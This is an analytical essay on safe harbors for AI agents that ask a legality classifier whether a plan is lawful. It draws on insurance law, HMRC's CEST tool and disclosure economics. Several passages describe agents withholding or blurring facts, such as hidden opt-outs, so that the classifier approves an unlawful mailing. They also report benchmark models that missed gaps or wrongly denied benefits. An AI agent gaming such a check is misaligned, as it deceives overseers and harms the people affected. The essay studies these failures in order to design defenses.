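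The IRS's rules set a wide duty to disclose but a narrower ground for forfeiture, which suits agents well. An agent can easily add the 90 replies to its query, so the rules can reasonably require it to include any fact that might matter. Ending the protection whenever such a fact is missing would be harsher than necessary, because the principal could lose it over a fact that the classifier would have considered and dismissed.

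### How much protection an omission should cost

Once a missing fact counts as material, the law still has to decide whether the principal loses protection for the whole action or only for the part the fact concerns. The choice hardly matters if the retailer's mailing was otherwise lawful. Suppose the fine is $100 for each unlawful message, and 1,200 of the 40,000 messages went to people who had opted out. The retailer owes $120,000 either way, because the other 38,800 messages were legal and needed no protection.

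The choice matters when the classifier has also made a mistake. Suppose the email lacks a postal address, which US law requires in marketing email. The agent gave the classifier the full text, but the classifier missed the problem, so all 40,000 messages are unlawful. If the retailer loses its protection entirely, it owes $4 million. If it loses protection only where its omission mattered, it still owes $120,000, but the faithful description of the email's text protects it from the classifier's error. Under total loss, the retailer would therefore pay an extra $3.88 million for a mistake unrelated to the opt-outs.

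Existing practice is mixed on whether missing facts end all of the protection or only part of it. The IRS may modify a ruling instead of revoking it, so a taxpayer could lose only part of its protection. OIG rescinded Caring Voice Coalition's entire opinion. In the Medical Protection Society's case, the missing facts concerned civil claims, which the society said made up only about 20% of the legal services in question. But both sides accepted that the ruling could bind HMRC only if the society had fully disclosed how it handled those claims, so the judge did not have to consider whether the rest of the ruling could still apply.

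A business that buys insurance has to tell the insurer about the risk, much as an agent has to tell a classifier about its plan. English law used to let the insurer refuse every claim because of an innocent omission, even if full disclosure would have led it to charge only a slightly higher premium, according to Marsh's *Insurance Act Adviser New Regime of Proportionate Remedies* (2016). Mr Justice Leggatt called this "a blot on English insurance law" (quoted in Marsh's *Insurance Act 2015 Proportionate Remedies*, 2016), and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered it too harsh and inflexible. The law has since dropped this rule for most cases.

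The Insurance Act 2015 replaced total loss with what Mishcon de Reya's *The Insurance Act 2015 10 years on* describes as a scale of proportionate remedies. Under section 8 of the Act, in the part on *The duty of fair presentation*, an insurer has no remedy at all unless it shows that full disclosure would have led it to refuse the contract or to insist on different terms. If the omission was neither deliberate nor reckless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done, as the official commentary on the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) explains:

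- If it would have refused the contract, it can refuse all claims but must return the premiums.
- If it would have added a condition, the contract applies as if it had contained that condition.
- If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion. An insurer that charged £6,000 but would have charged £8,000 pays three quarters of each claim.

A proportional reduction does not work well for a legality classifier, because the classifier charges no premium for risk. There is no good reason to cut the retailer's protection by 3% for every message just because the 1,200 people make up 3% of the mailing. Under that rule, the retailer would pay only $3.60 of each $120 in fines for emailing people who had told it to stop.

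The rule on added conditions carries over much better. If the retailer had disclosed the opt-outs, a good classifier would have approved the mailing on condition that the agent first removed those 1,200 people. The law can treat the verdict as if it had contained that condition, which leaves the retailer protected for the other 38,800 messages and liable for the 1,200. But if an agent omits that a shop is splitting $27,000 into three cash deposits to avoid a bank report, no condition would make the plan legal, so protection should end for all three deposits.

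Withdrawing an opinion can also affect people who had no part in the omission. King & Spalding reported that after withdrawing Caring Voice Coalition's opinion, OIG issued a letter promising not to sanction drug companies that followed stated safeguards. A safe harbor for agents could similarly protect a mailing company that sent the retailer's emails without knowing about the opt-outs.

### Honest and deliberate omissions

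Limiting the loss of protection to the affected messages is fair to a retailer that made an honest mistake, but it does little to discourage deliberate concealment. A retailer that deliberately hides the 1,200 opt-outs pays nothing if nobody notices and $120,000 if someone does, which is what it would have owed without the query. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, its expected bill is $12,000, or $10 per person, which may be less than it expects to earn from mailing them.

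Losing all protection deters less than it seems to. In an otherwise lawful mailing, the retailer would still owe only $120,000, because it needed no protection for the other messages. It would pay more only if the classifier had made another mistake. Deliberate omissions therefore need a separate penalty for the false query. In US tax rulings, the perjury declaration provides one. The Insurance Act's schedule on *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches* provides another by letting the insurer keep the premiums as well as refuse all claims. A safe harbor for agents could impose a fine for each deliberately incomplete query, or exclude the principal from the safe harbor for a year.

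The Act's definition of a bad motive could also be useful for agents. A breach counts as deliberate or reckless if the insured business knew that it was breaking its duty of disclosure or "did not care" whether it was. A retailer that deletes the opt-out column before giving its agent the customer list acts knowingly. One that never lets its agents see the opt-out database, and never checks what their queries leave out, arguably does not care. Both findings would concern the people who set up the agent, so a court would not have to decide what the agent believed. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* notes that the Act requires the insurer to prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless.

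According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), English law requires a consumer only to take reasonable care not to mislead the insurer, whereas even an innocent omission by a business can give the insurer a remedy. Lawmakers could make the same distinction for agents. A person whose shopping agent overlooks an obscure import rule is in a poor position to supervise it, while a retailer with 40,000 customers can be expected to know what is in its own database. The drawback is that people harmed by a consumer's agent might have no remedy.

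### Whether strict conditions make the promise worthless

Firms could reasonably object that a promise with so many conditions is not worth having. People usually decide whether a fact was material after something has gone wrong, when any missing fact will look important. The Medical Protection Society had its accountants write a detailed letter, received a clear answer, relied on it for almost ten years and still faced a bill for £5.8 million. Firms that expect the same treatment may stop asking whether their plans are legal.

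The usual reply is that even a strict rule still protects the applicant against mistakes about the law, which are much harder for it to prevent than mistakes about its own records. This protection made the 2019 tax ruling valuable to the company that received it, even though the IRS eventually changed its mind.

Defenders of strict conditions can also point out that authorities seldom use them. According to King & Spalding's *OIG Rescinds Advisory Opinion Regarding a Patient Assistance Charity Program*, the withdrawal of opinion 06-04 was the first in OIG's history. This supports their case less than it seems to, because it could mean either that applicants are usually candid or that OIG seldom finds out when they are not. Opinion 06-04 stood for more than eleven years before OIG withdrew it.

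The reply justifies ending the protection over a material omission, even an honest one, but not making an honest applicant bear the consequences of classifier mistakes unrelated to the omission. If honest principals lose protection only where the missing fact mattered, the objection is much weaker. An honest firm could then never do worse by asking, apart from the small cost of the query and the record it leaves.

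## How a classifier should treat facts it was not told

A materiality test deals with an omission after someone has found it, which may take years. The classifier meets the same gap as soon as the query arrives. If the retailer's agent asks whether it may email 40,000 past customers and writes nothing about opt-outs, the classifier could do any of these:

- **Assume the ordinary case.** Most shops remove people who opt out, so the mailing is probably legal and the verdict is "permitted".
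- **Assume the worst.** Some recipients may have opted out, so the verdict is "forbidden" until the agent shows otherwise.
- **Ask.** The classifier gives no verdict until the agent has reported how many recipients have opted out.

Some US colleges promise that if an applicant submits no test score, they will assume the score they would expect from the rest of the application, ignoring the omission itself. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) calls this the "no adverse inference" rule. A more suspicious college would assume the average score of similar applicants who chose not to submit, which is lower if people tend to hide bad scores. The rule treats applicants who never took the test fairly, but it also benefits those who took it and did badly.

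### When agents have a reason to disclose

A suspicious reader can sometimes get the facts without demanding them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who may conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which economists call unraveling.

Suppose agents for three shops ask the classifier about similar mailings. Each agent has information on when, if ever, its shop last removed opt-outs from its mailing list, and the classifier can check the date in a log. The probability that the mailing is legal is 0.9 if the shop last removed them this morning, 0.6 if it last did so in the spring, and 0.2 if it never has. The classifier scores each query by this probability, and each agent aims for a high score.

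If all three agents omit the date, the classifier can only give each the average score, 0.57. The first agent can raise its score to 0.9 by disclosing its date. The average for the other two is then 0.4, so the second agent discloses and gets 0.6. Only the agent whose shop never removed anyone still omits the date, and the classifier can score it at 0.2. In Milgrom's model, the buyer likewise assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavorable facts, and the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

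The argument assumes that agents can hide the date but not forge it, that they can disclose it without effort or expense, and that the classifier knows every agent has it. Milgrom's version also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody can verify that for an agent with access to thousands of files.

Unraveling also requires that agents gain from every improvement in their score, and they don't when the verdict is only "permitted" or "forbidden". Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, shows how it can then fail. Suppose the classifier permits any mailing with at least a 0.5 chance of being legal. If all three agents omit the date, the classifier permits all three mailings because their average chance is 0.57. The first agent has no reason to disclose the date, because a better score would get it the same verdict. The third shop therefore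 gets permission for a mailing that is probably illegal.

The same model has another stable outcome, in which the classifier refuses every query without a date. The first two agents then disclose and get permission, and the third does not. A designer can choose this outcome by programming the refusal in advance. People don't reliably become this suspicious on their own. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory games in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

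### When an agent may not have the fact

The shop may have kept no log, or the agent may have no access to it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who are reluctant to release forecasts. In Dye's model, as Lipman presents it, the person asked has the evidence with some probability and otherwise has none, and nobody can prove that they lack it. The score for silence, *s*, then has to satisfy

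*s* = E[*v* | the agent lacks the fact, or *v* ≤ *s*]

where *v* is the score the agent would get if the classifier knew the fact, and E means the average over agents who fit the description after the bar.

Suppose there are 600 agents, and half of them don't know the date. The other 300 divide equally among dates that would earn scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The 200 agents with the better dates disclose them. The 400 silent agents are then the 300 that don't know the date, whose average is 0.57, and 100 that are hiding a 0.2. If each silent agent gets the average for the whole silent group, it scores 0.475. An agent that hides the bad date thus more than doubles its score, while agents that really don't know the date drop from 0.57 to 0.475.

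If only one agent in ten lacks the date, the score for omitting it falls to about 0.29. A law requiring shops to keep an opt-out log would therefore make hiding the date less rewarding, because fewer agents could plausibly claim not to have it.

Announcing a harsher score in advance would not make the scores more accurate. Hart (2015) reports in *Evidence Games* that, under natural conditions, a reader who commits to a reward rule in advance gets the same outcome as one who decides after seeing the evidence. But these models assume that what the agent knows is fixed. An AI agent can often look up a date in seconds, and a low score for ignorance gives it a reason to look. This is a good argument for scoring agents more harshly than people, at least on facts in the principal's own records.

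Leniency toward silence can also affect what a firm does before it asks. In Lipman's example, a manager chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and a gamble worth 6 or 0 with equal chances, which averages 3. If investors expect the safe project and value a silent firm at 4, a manager who cares only about the current share price prefers the gamble, because the manager can announce a success and hide a failure. Similarly, a retailer could buy a cheap customer list of unknown origin, then disclose its history only if it turned out to be clean.

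### A classifier that never rewards withholding

Computer scientists have tried to build classifiers that give people no reason to withhold facts. They call the setting partial verification. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) defines it as one where each person can pass for only some of the other types. For example, an agent with a bad date can pass for one with no date by withholding it, but can't pass for one with a good date.

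*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li et al., 2021) studies applicants for credit or college places. Each applicant has values for a fixed list of features, though some values are naturally missing. Applicants know how the classifier works and want it to accept them. They can leave any feature blank but cannot change a value. The classifier could reject anyone who left a blank if every applicant had complete data, but, as in Dye's model, some applicants leave blanks because they never had the value.

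A classifier *f* assigns each application 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. The paper calls *f* truthful if *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x*′ is the application *x* with some features blanked out, so a full application never does worse than a shortened version of it. Limiting the search to truthful classifiers loses nothing, because for any classifier that applicants can exploit, some truthful one gives every applicant the same result they would have obtained by withholding features.

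Making a classifier truthful can hurt people whose information is missing for innocent reasons. In the paper's example, a college wants to accept applicants who did well on the ACT, a US admissions test, and never took the rival SAT. But if it accepts them, it will also accept applicants who did well on the ACT and badly on the SAT, because they would hide their SAT scores. With the example's numbers, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups.

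One of the paper's methods changes logistic regression, a standard technique that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The classifier accepts an applicant if

σ(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ) ≥ 0.5, where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the features, β₁ to βₖ are their weights and β₀ is a constant. The researchers rescale every feature so that it is never negative, count a blank as zero, and prohibit negative weights by resetting any that fall below zero during training. Leaving a feature blank can then never raise an applicant's total. A feature that counts against people, such as missed payments, needs an inverted copy. For example, an applicant might get ten points minus one for each missed payment, and none for leaving the item blank. In effect, the classifier treats each blank separately as the worst possible answer.

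The researchers tested their methods on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right half the time. They deleted a fifth of all values at random to imitate innocent gaps, then compared how classifiers did when applicants reported everything they had and when applicants withheld whatever it helped them to hide. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs, using all the features and sorting numerical ones into ranges. The ordinary version fills each blank with the average or most common value, which amounts to assuming that the missing fact is typical.

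| Data | Ordinary, nothing withheld | Ordinary, applicants withhold | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Withholding made the ordinary classifier almost useless on the Polish and Taiwanese data. Non-negative weights prevented this and lowered performance by at most three percentage points when everyone was candid.

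The advantage was less consistent in other tests. With only four features and no sorting into ranges, the non-negative version was right 49.9% of the time on the Taiwanese data. The ordinary version did about as well as the best truthful method on the Australian and Polish data. The values it filled in there happened to be unfavorable, so applicants had little to gain from leaving blanks. The experiments also simulated the withholding, so they show what perfectly calculating applicants could do but don't measure how often real applicants would withhold facts.

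### Why the method does not carry over to free text

A credit application has a box for each feature, so the classifier can detect which ones are blank, but a query in ordinary prose doesn't show what was left out. For example, if an agent writes "a shop may email its past customers", nothing in the query indicates that it omitted whether any of them had opted out.

Besides deleting a sentence, an agent can make it vaguer while keeping it true, for example by replacing "1,200 people who opted out by phone" with "some customers with contact preferences". Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that nobody lies, but an agent can write that nobody has opted out. A language model also has no single weight for opt-outs that its designer could keep from going negative.

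The definition of truthfulness carries over, but it is very demanding. If the classifier approves a short description, it must also approve every longer true description that an agent could have shortened to it. Some past customers have opted out, so a truthful classifier would have to refuse the bare question about past customers. It would also have to refuse the next version if that version did not mention the unsubscribe link or the postal address. Without a fixed list of facts to check, some unstated fact could almost always make the act illegal, so the classifier would refuse nearly everything.

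The paper's theory also offers a solution. It proves that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of checklists. An applicant passes by satisfying any one checklist, and fails a checklist by leaving any of its items blank. A legality classifier for marketing email could work this way. One checklist might cover mailings to past customers and require the date of the last opt-out check, while another might require proof that each recipient had asked for the emails. An agent could still describe the mailing in prose, but it would also have to complete a checklist. The classifier would assume the worst about any item left blank and the ordinary case about anything else the agent did not mention.

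Publishing the checklists would show dishonest agents which facts matter. Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that applicants already know the classifier. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues drop this assumption in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), where applicants can change their features with some effort. They find that releasing some information about a classifier can make it more accurate, because it may help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. This result counts against the idea that secrecy is always safer, though it doesn't settle how much a legality classifier should reveal.

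### A duty to volunteer or a duty to answer

A checklist shifts the work of deciding which facts matter to whoever writes it. British insurance law made this change for consumers. The Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* explains that the Marine Insurance Act 1906 required people buying insurance to volunteer everything a "prudent insurer" would consider relevant. The Commission recommended abolishing that duty and requiring insurers to ask for what they want to know.

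The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* replaced the consumer's duty to volunteer relevant facts with a duty to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. Whether a consumer took enough care depends partly on how clear and specific the insurer's questions were. If the insurer asked a clear and specific question, courts presume that the consumer knew the subject was relevant, unless the consumer shows otherwise.

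CMS's *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023) notes that a consumer's statement can still be a misrepresentation if it is literally true but incomplete. Australia made a similar change in October 2021, according to DAC Beachcroft's *New duty on consumers to take reasonable care in Australia* (2021). MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* describes a New Zealand duty that closely follows the British one.

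Suppose the classifier asks the retailer's agent how many recipients have opted out by any channel, including by phone. If the agent answers "none", the query is now inaccurate instead of incomplete, which is much easier to establish later from the shop's records. The agent might answer that it doesn't know, and Dye's problem returns, but an auditor can test that answer too by looking at which files the agent had opened. The classifier can withhold its verdict until the agent has checked.

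The main weakness of a duty to answer is that nobody can ask about everything. If the shop's phone system has been silently discarding opt-outs since June, a standard question about opt-outs won't reveal them. Under a pure duty to answer, a retailer that knows about the fault could keep quiet and still be protected. Parliament accepted this risk for consumers in the 2012 reform, since they often can't tell what an insurer would find relevant. British businesses still have to volunteer material facts to insurers, and a safe harbor could require the same of retailers but not of people with shopping agents. Britain's tax authority already runs a tool that asks users questions, and it is bound by the result only if the answers were accurate.

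### Whether language models notice what is missing

A classifier that relies on its own questions has to notice when facts are missing. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four AI systems could do this, using 250 questions about unemployment benefits developed with Colorado's labor department. In 56% of the questions, they removed facts that an official would need before deciding. They gave the systems the relevant law and official guidance, then checked whether the systems declined to decide the incomplete cases.

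The systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but on average recognized only 15% of the incomplete cases as incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, recognizing 30%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 8%. Cases with a single missing fact were especially hard to recognize. GPT-5.2 recognized 70% of the cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 recognized only 7% of those with one. The retailer's query may be missing only the opt-outs, which would make it hard for a classifier to recognize as incomplete.

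When facts were missing, the systems did not consistently assume either the ordinary case or the worst case. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 68% of the incomplete cases, even though none contained a disqualifying fact. A legality classifier that did the same would wrongly forbid many lawful acts. This would be safer for third parties but would discourage firms from consulting it.

Telling the models to withhold a decision when important facts were missing helped, but it could make them too cautious. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. The checklist method that Afane and colleagues propose worked better. One run of a model extracts the legal requirements from the official guide, a second marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, and a third reviews the result. The program decides the case only if no important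 gap remains. With Sonnet 4.5 used throughout, the method was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Merging the marking and the review into one run reduced its accuracy on incomplete cases to 70%.

The method treats an unstated fact as unknown and does not let it favor either side. It also treats uncontradicted statements as true, so it would accept a false claim that nobody had opted out. The test favored checklists because an official guide listed the facts that matter and the researchers removed facts entirely, whereas real descriptions are often vague. Newer models may do better without help, but Afane and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which larger models were no better at declining to answer and training for reasoning made models worse at it.

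A model that notices a missing fact may still fail to ask a useful question about it. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, found that LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in law, was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking about them. Under the test's original instructions, models could also predict a verdict without asking, so the researchers had to tell them explicitly to ask. In *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates consultations under Chinese and US law, GLM-5.1 mentioned 77% of the relevant facts in its final memo but scored only 36% for asking the follow-up questions the case called for.

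Other tests show what a good questioner would need to catch. *Thomson* (2026) includes a case in which a goat injures two farmhands, and the model should notice that the description omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. *InfoGatherer* (2026) removes details from bar exam questions and makes the model choose between asking a question and giving an answer. Most of these tests involve missing facts that nobody is trying to hide. *PLawBench* (2026) is closer to the retailer's case because its consultations also reflect clients who deliberately hide unfavorable details. But those clients still want good legal advice, whereas an agent seeking a safe harbor may only want its plan classified as permitted.

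## The British tax tool that binds the authority only if the answers were accurate

HMRC's online questionnaire, Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST), classifies a working arrangement as employment or self-employment. The user picks answers to fixed questions, and a set of rules, rather than a language model, turns them into a result. The rules are public, since HMRC's *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST)* (2020) now includes a document that gives the outcome for each set of answers. CEST is the closest working example of a classifier whose operator promises to honor its results.

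HMRC launched CEST in March 2017 to help hirers apply the IR35 tax rules. These rules cover people who do an employee's job but bill for it through their own company, usually to pay less tax. In April 2017, public bodies became responsible for deciding which of their contractors the rules covered. Medium-sized and large private organizations followed in April 2021. A hirer that wrongly treats a contractor as self-employed may have to pay the missing tax itself.

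### The promise and its exceptions

HMRC promises in *ESM11010*, a page of its employment status manual, to stand by a CEST result if the information is accurate and the user followed its guidance. If the contract or the working arrangements later change materially, the promise lapses and the hirer should use CEST again. HMRC's *Disclaimer*, which users must accept before they start, also excludes results based on incorrect answers or "contrived arrangements", meaning steps taken to achieve a particular result.

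These conditions cover accuracy and correspondence but barely address completeness. In effect, the hirer must answer HMRC's questions but need not volunteer other facts about the job.

The exception for contrived arrangements goes further than requiring a faithful description. Suppose the retailer adds a line about a delivery to a promotional email only so that a classifier will treat it as a service notice, then submits the full text. The description is faithful, but an exception like HMRC's would still end the protection. A fixed questionnaire needs this exception because it cannot detect why a hirer arranged things as it did. A language model given the whole email can assess whether the delivery line makes any difference, so a safe harbor for agents would need the exception less.

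Under the disclaimer, HMRC treats an incorrect answer as "evidence of deliberate non-compliance", which can lead to higher penalties, even though people sometimes answer incorrectly because they misunderstood the question.

An unfavorable result can also create a duty to notify HMRC. According to HMRC's *UTT13200*, a large business must generally do so if CEST classifies its workers as employees, it treats them as self-employed anyway, and the tax at stake passes £5 million. A business that never used CEST has no such result to report. Lawmakers might want a "forbidden" verdict to have similar consequences for agents, but then principals with doubtful plans would have a reason not to consult the classifier.

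### How a sincere answer became an inaccurate one

The new rules covered public bodies first, and many applied them wrongly. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022) found that government departments and agencies had paid, owed or expected to owe £263 million in additional tax, according to their 2020–21 accounts. The Department for Work and Pensions accounted for £87.9 million of this. In every case of non-compliance, HMRC concluded that the public body had not taken reasonable care to prevent errors, including when it answered CEST's questions.

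The £263 million covers every kind of failure to apply the rules, so it does not measure the cost of wrong CEST answers. HMRC itself made the findings about care. It had not explained at the outset what it would count as reasonable care, and no public body had challenged its decisions in court.

One of the two most common mistakes was to overestimate how much financial risk contractors bore, and the other was about substitutes. Employees have to do their own work, so a contractor who is free to send someone else is less likely to be an employee.

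Suppose a department hires a programmer who works through a company. The contract lets the department refuse any substitute the programmer sends, but the manager has never refused one and would welcome anyone qualified. One question in the original version of CEST was whether the manager would "ever reject" a substitute with equivalent skills and security clearance. The manager answers that the department would always accept one, and that the programmer would have to pay the substitute. CEST classifies the programmer as self-employed based on those two answers.

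The manager has correctly described what the department would do. But HMRC's *ESM0530* explains that the test is whether the worker has a right to send a substitute, not whether anyone uses it. Since the contract lets the department refuse, HMRC considers the answer wrong and is no longer bound by the result. The department then owes the tax, even though the manager did not lie or hide anything.

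It is debatable whether the answer was inaccurate. Taken literally, the question asked for a prediction, and the manager's prediction may well have been right. The answer was wrong only under HMRC's interpretation of the question, which users had to find in guidance that the National Audit Office described as long, detailed and not integrated into the tool. HMRC still says that it stands behind results where the user "used [CEST] correctly" (Recruiter, *HMRC to 'revise' IR35 CEST tool*, 2025), but the law firm Macfarlanes points out that correct use is partly subjective (*Employment tax update May 2025*, 2025). An authority's promise to stand behind a result is worth much less if the authority can decide afterwards what its question meant.

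HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, blamed the departments, telling MPs that departments understood the tax rules but did not know their own contractual arrangements (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022). Of the first 16 public bodies that HMRC assessed, 11 had complied, and central government departments struggled most. Another HMRC official suggested that decision-makers in other bodies were closer to the hiring. The MPs put some of the blame on HMRC, which had given public bodies two months or less with its new guidance and tools (Public Accounts Committee, *Lessons from implementing IR35 reforms*, 2022).

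Both explanations are plausible. In a large department, one office may hold the contract while a manager elsewhere answers the questions, just as one of the retailer's agents may record opt-outs while another writes the query. The two problems need different fixes, because clearer wording would help a manager who thought the question was about practice but not one who had never seen the contract and needs a copy.

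The Medical Protection Society lost its tax ruling through nearly the opposite mistake. It disclosed its formal powers but not how it used them in practice. Applicants often cannot tell which of these matters legally, so a classifier should ask for both instead of letting the agent choose.

### Better wording, and mistakes that wording cannot fix

CEST now asks whether the client has "the right to reject a substitute". Under HMRC's *ESM11045*, any right to refuse counts, even if the client does not use it. In HMRC's example, a furniture company hires an interior designer who wants to send another designer in her place. If the company could refuse, the answer is yes, even if it would accept the replacement this time.

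The new question would probably have caught the programmer's case, but it can still mislead. If a contract specifies that the worker will do the work and does not mention substitutes, HMRC counts that as a right to reject them. A manager who finds no mention of such a right in the contract could sincerely answer no. Interpreting a contract that does not mention substitutes is a legal question, although Harra told MPs that CEST's 37 questions were factual and needed no expert knowledge of tax.

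A classifier for marketing email would have the same flaw if the agent had to tell it whether the retailer has the right to email these people, instead of how many of them have opted out.

HMRC revised CEST again on April 30, 2025, mostly to simplify its language. According to Northridge Law's *Legal update*, the most substantive change was a new question on whether a contract is or will be in place. HMRC said the underlying technical principles had not changed.

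Public bodies are still finding old mistakes. Ingham (2026), in *Foreign Office puts 438 of 500 contractor roles inside IR35 after review*, reported that the Foreign Office classified 211 of its 452 contractor engagements as outside IR35 in 2024–25, but only 62 of 500 the next year. Dave Chaplin, who runs the compliance firm IR35 Shield and often criticizes CEST, says the department's process used the tool. The department has not explained how the errors occurred, so it is unclear whether they came from the answers it gave the tool.

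A hirer can wait years to learn whether its decisions will stand. HMRC began checking the Cabinet Office's decisions in 2019 and concluded in October 2025 that the department had not taken reasonable care (Ingham, 2026, *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling*). For years in between, the department stated in its accounts that it had applied the rules with care. It is unclear whether CEST played any part.

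The Home Office has set aside £80.7 million because it treated some contracts as outsourced services and later found that they were supplies of workers, according to The Global Recruiter's *Home Office Sets Aside £80.7m For IR35 failings* (2026). The mistake came before anyone considered employment status, and a better questionnaire does not help a hirer that sees no need to fill it in. The retailer's agent could likewise decide that a mailing is not marketing and never query the classifier. It would then have no verdict to rely on, which is the right result, but the safe harbor would not have prevented the unlawful emails.

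### When CEST gives no answer

CEST can also return "unable to determine". HMRC estimated that this happened in 15% of cases between March 2017 and October 2019, and in 20% after it updated the tool in 2019, the National Audit Office reported. The share was still 19% in 2023–24 for contractors working through a company or other intermediary, according to Computer Weekly's *IR35*.

HMRC defends these results in its *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) usage data* by saying that CEST decides a case only when the answers make the status certain, and that deciding more cases would require more complex questions for everyone. That is reasonable when a person already has to answer 37 questions. An agent with access to the facts could easily answer 200, so a classifier for agents could use more questions before returning no decision.

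The language models that Afane and colleagues tested on unemployment benefits usually made the opposite error by deciding cases they should have left open. The comparison is loose because those cases lacked facts, while CEST mostly withholds a result when it has all its answers but they support different conclusions.

A recent dispute over football referees raises doubts about whether all of CEST's undetermined cases are really close. HMRC argued for about a decade that referees engaged by Professional Game Match Officials Ltd were employees. On May 1, 2026 (the date given in CoComply's *What if HMRC’s CEST tool is unable to make an IR35 determination?*), a tribunal ruled that they were self-employed, and HMRC decided not to appeal. Chaplin says that CEST returns an undetermined result on the facts of the case, but the judge said the case was not finely balanced. HMRC responded that the litigation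 confirmed its longstanding approach, as quoted in *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends* (Young, 2026).

Chaplin sells a competing service, and this is only one case. If the test is right, "unable to determine" can result from gaps in CEST's questions or in HMRC's view of the law. After that result, the hirer still has to decide the contractor's status and has no promise to rely on if it decides wrongly. An authority's classifier gives the authority's reading of the law. A hirer needs that reading for protection against the authority, but courts may read the law differently.

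### No record of the answers

HMRC counts CEST results but does not store individual results or collect the identities of users or workers. It says this anonymity gives users confidence in the tool. Users can download a copy of their answers and the reasoning, and HMRC's *ESM11170* recommends that they keep it.

Suppose HMRC questions the programmer's status four years later and the department has no copy of the result. HMRC cannot look it up either, so the department has to find another way to show what it entered. Answering the questions again would show only how the current version of CEST treats the department's current answers. Reconstructing the old version might also be difficult. Computer Weekly reported that HMRC once deleted CEST's source code from a public site by mistake and, although it restored the code, lost the data about past updates.

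A saved copy shows which answers led to the result, but the department still needs the contract and evidence of its working practices to show that the answers were true. The copy also doesn't show whether the manager tried other answers first. The insurer Kingsbridge says that in CEST's early days some hirers ran the tool several times and then chose the result they wanted. This is anecdotal, and HMRC's lack of records makes it hard to find out how common the practice was.

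Anonymity does let hirers check an arrangement they are unsure about without alerting HMRC, which may lead some to correct mistakes they would otherwise leave. A safe harbor could keep this benefit by allowing anonymous queries for information but protecting principals only when they rely on a recorded query.

### Whether HMRC honors results it dislikes

Critics say HMRC abandons CEST when it dislikes the result. Their best-known example is an engineering contractor whom HMRC began investigating in November 2019 over £100,000 in tax. Qdos, which represented the contractor, says it showed HMRC in July 2021 that CEST had placed the contracts outside IR35. HMRC continued for another 18 months before accepting that the contractor had complied. In Computer Weekly's *HMRC slammed for ‘needlessly’ pursuing CEST-assured outside-IR35 contractor*, Qdos's chief executive, Seb Maley, asked how anyone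 could trust the tool if HMRC did not.

HMRC said it could not discuss the case because of taxpayer confidentiality. It said that, in general, it is right to make enquiries when it has reason to believe tax may be owed, and that it stands by CEST's results if users give accurate information and follow its guidance.

The contractor ended up owing nothing, but spent more than three years under investigation, and the CEST result did not end it quickly. This example does not establish that HMRC disowns results it dislikes. A case in which HMRC accepted that the answers were correct and still demanded the tax would be better evidence. HMRC could hardly promise that a result would end an investigation quickly, because its promise depends on accurate answers and it has to be able to check them. A safe harbor for agents would have the same limit, although an authority could agree to ask only about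 the facts once a principal produced a permissive verdict.

Fewer hirers and contractors now seem to find the promise useful. The number of results CEST gave for contractors working through intermediaries fell from 512,025 in 2021–22 to 138,758 in 2023–24. The figures fit both Chaplin's view that the tool's flaws caused the fall and HMRC's account that it always expected use to fall as employers became familiar with the 2021 reforms.

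### What a language model would change

CEST's fixed rules make it easy to test whether a mistake mattered. In the programmer's case, anyone could change only the answer about substitutes and see whether the result changed. If the manager says that the department can refuse a substitute, the result depends on other factors, and CEST might still classify the programmer as self-employed. The same test would take many runs with a language model.

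On the other hand, a language model could have prevented the manager's mistake. CEST has no box for "we could refuse, but we never would". A manager could write that to a language model, or attach the contract and let the model find the clause. Attaching the contract would also shift responsibility, because the department would have disclosed its right to refuse. If the model then overlooked the clause, whoever guarantees the verdict should bear the cost. The department would remain responsible for attaching the right contract and reporting any verbal agreement that had changed it.

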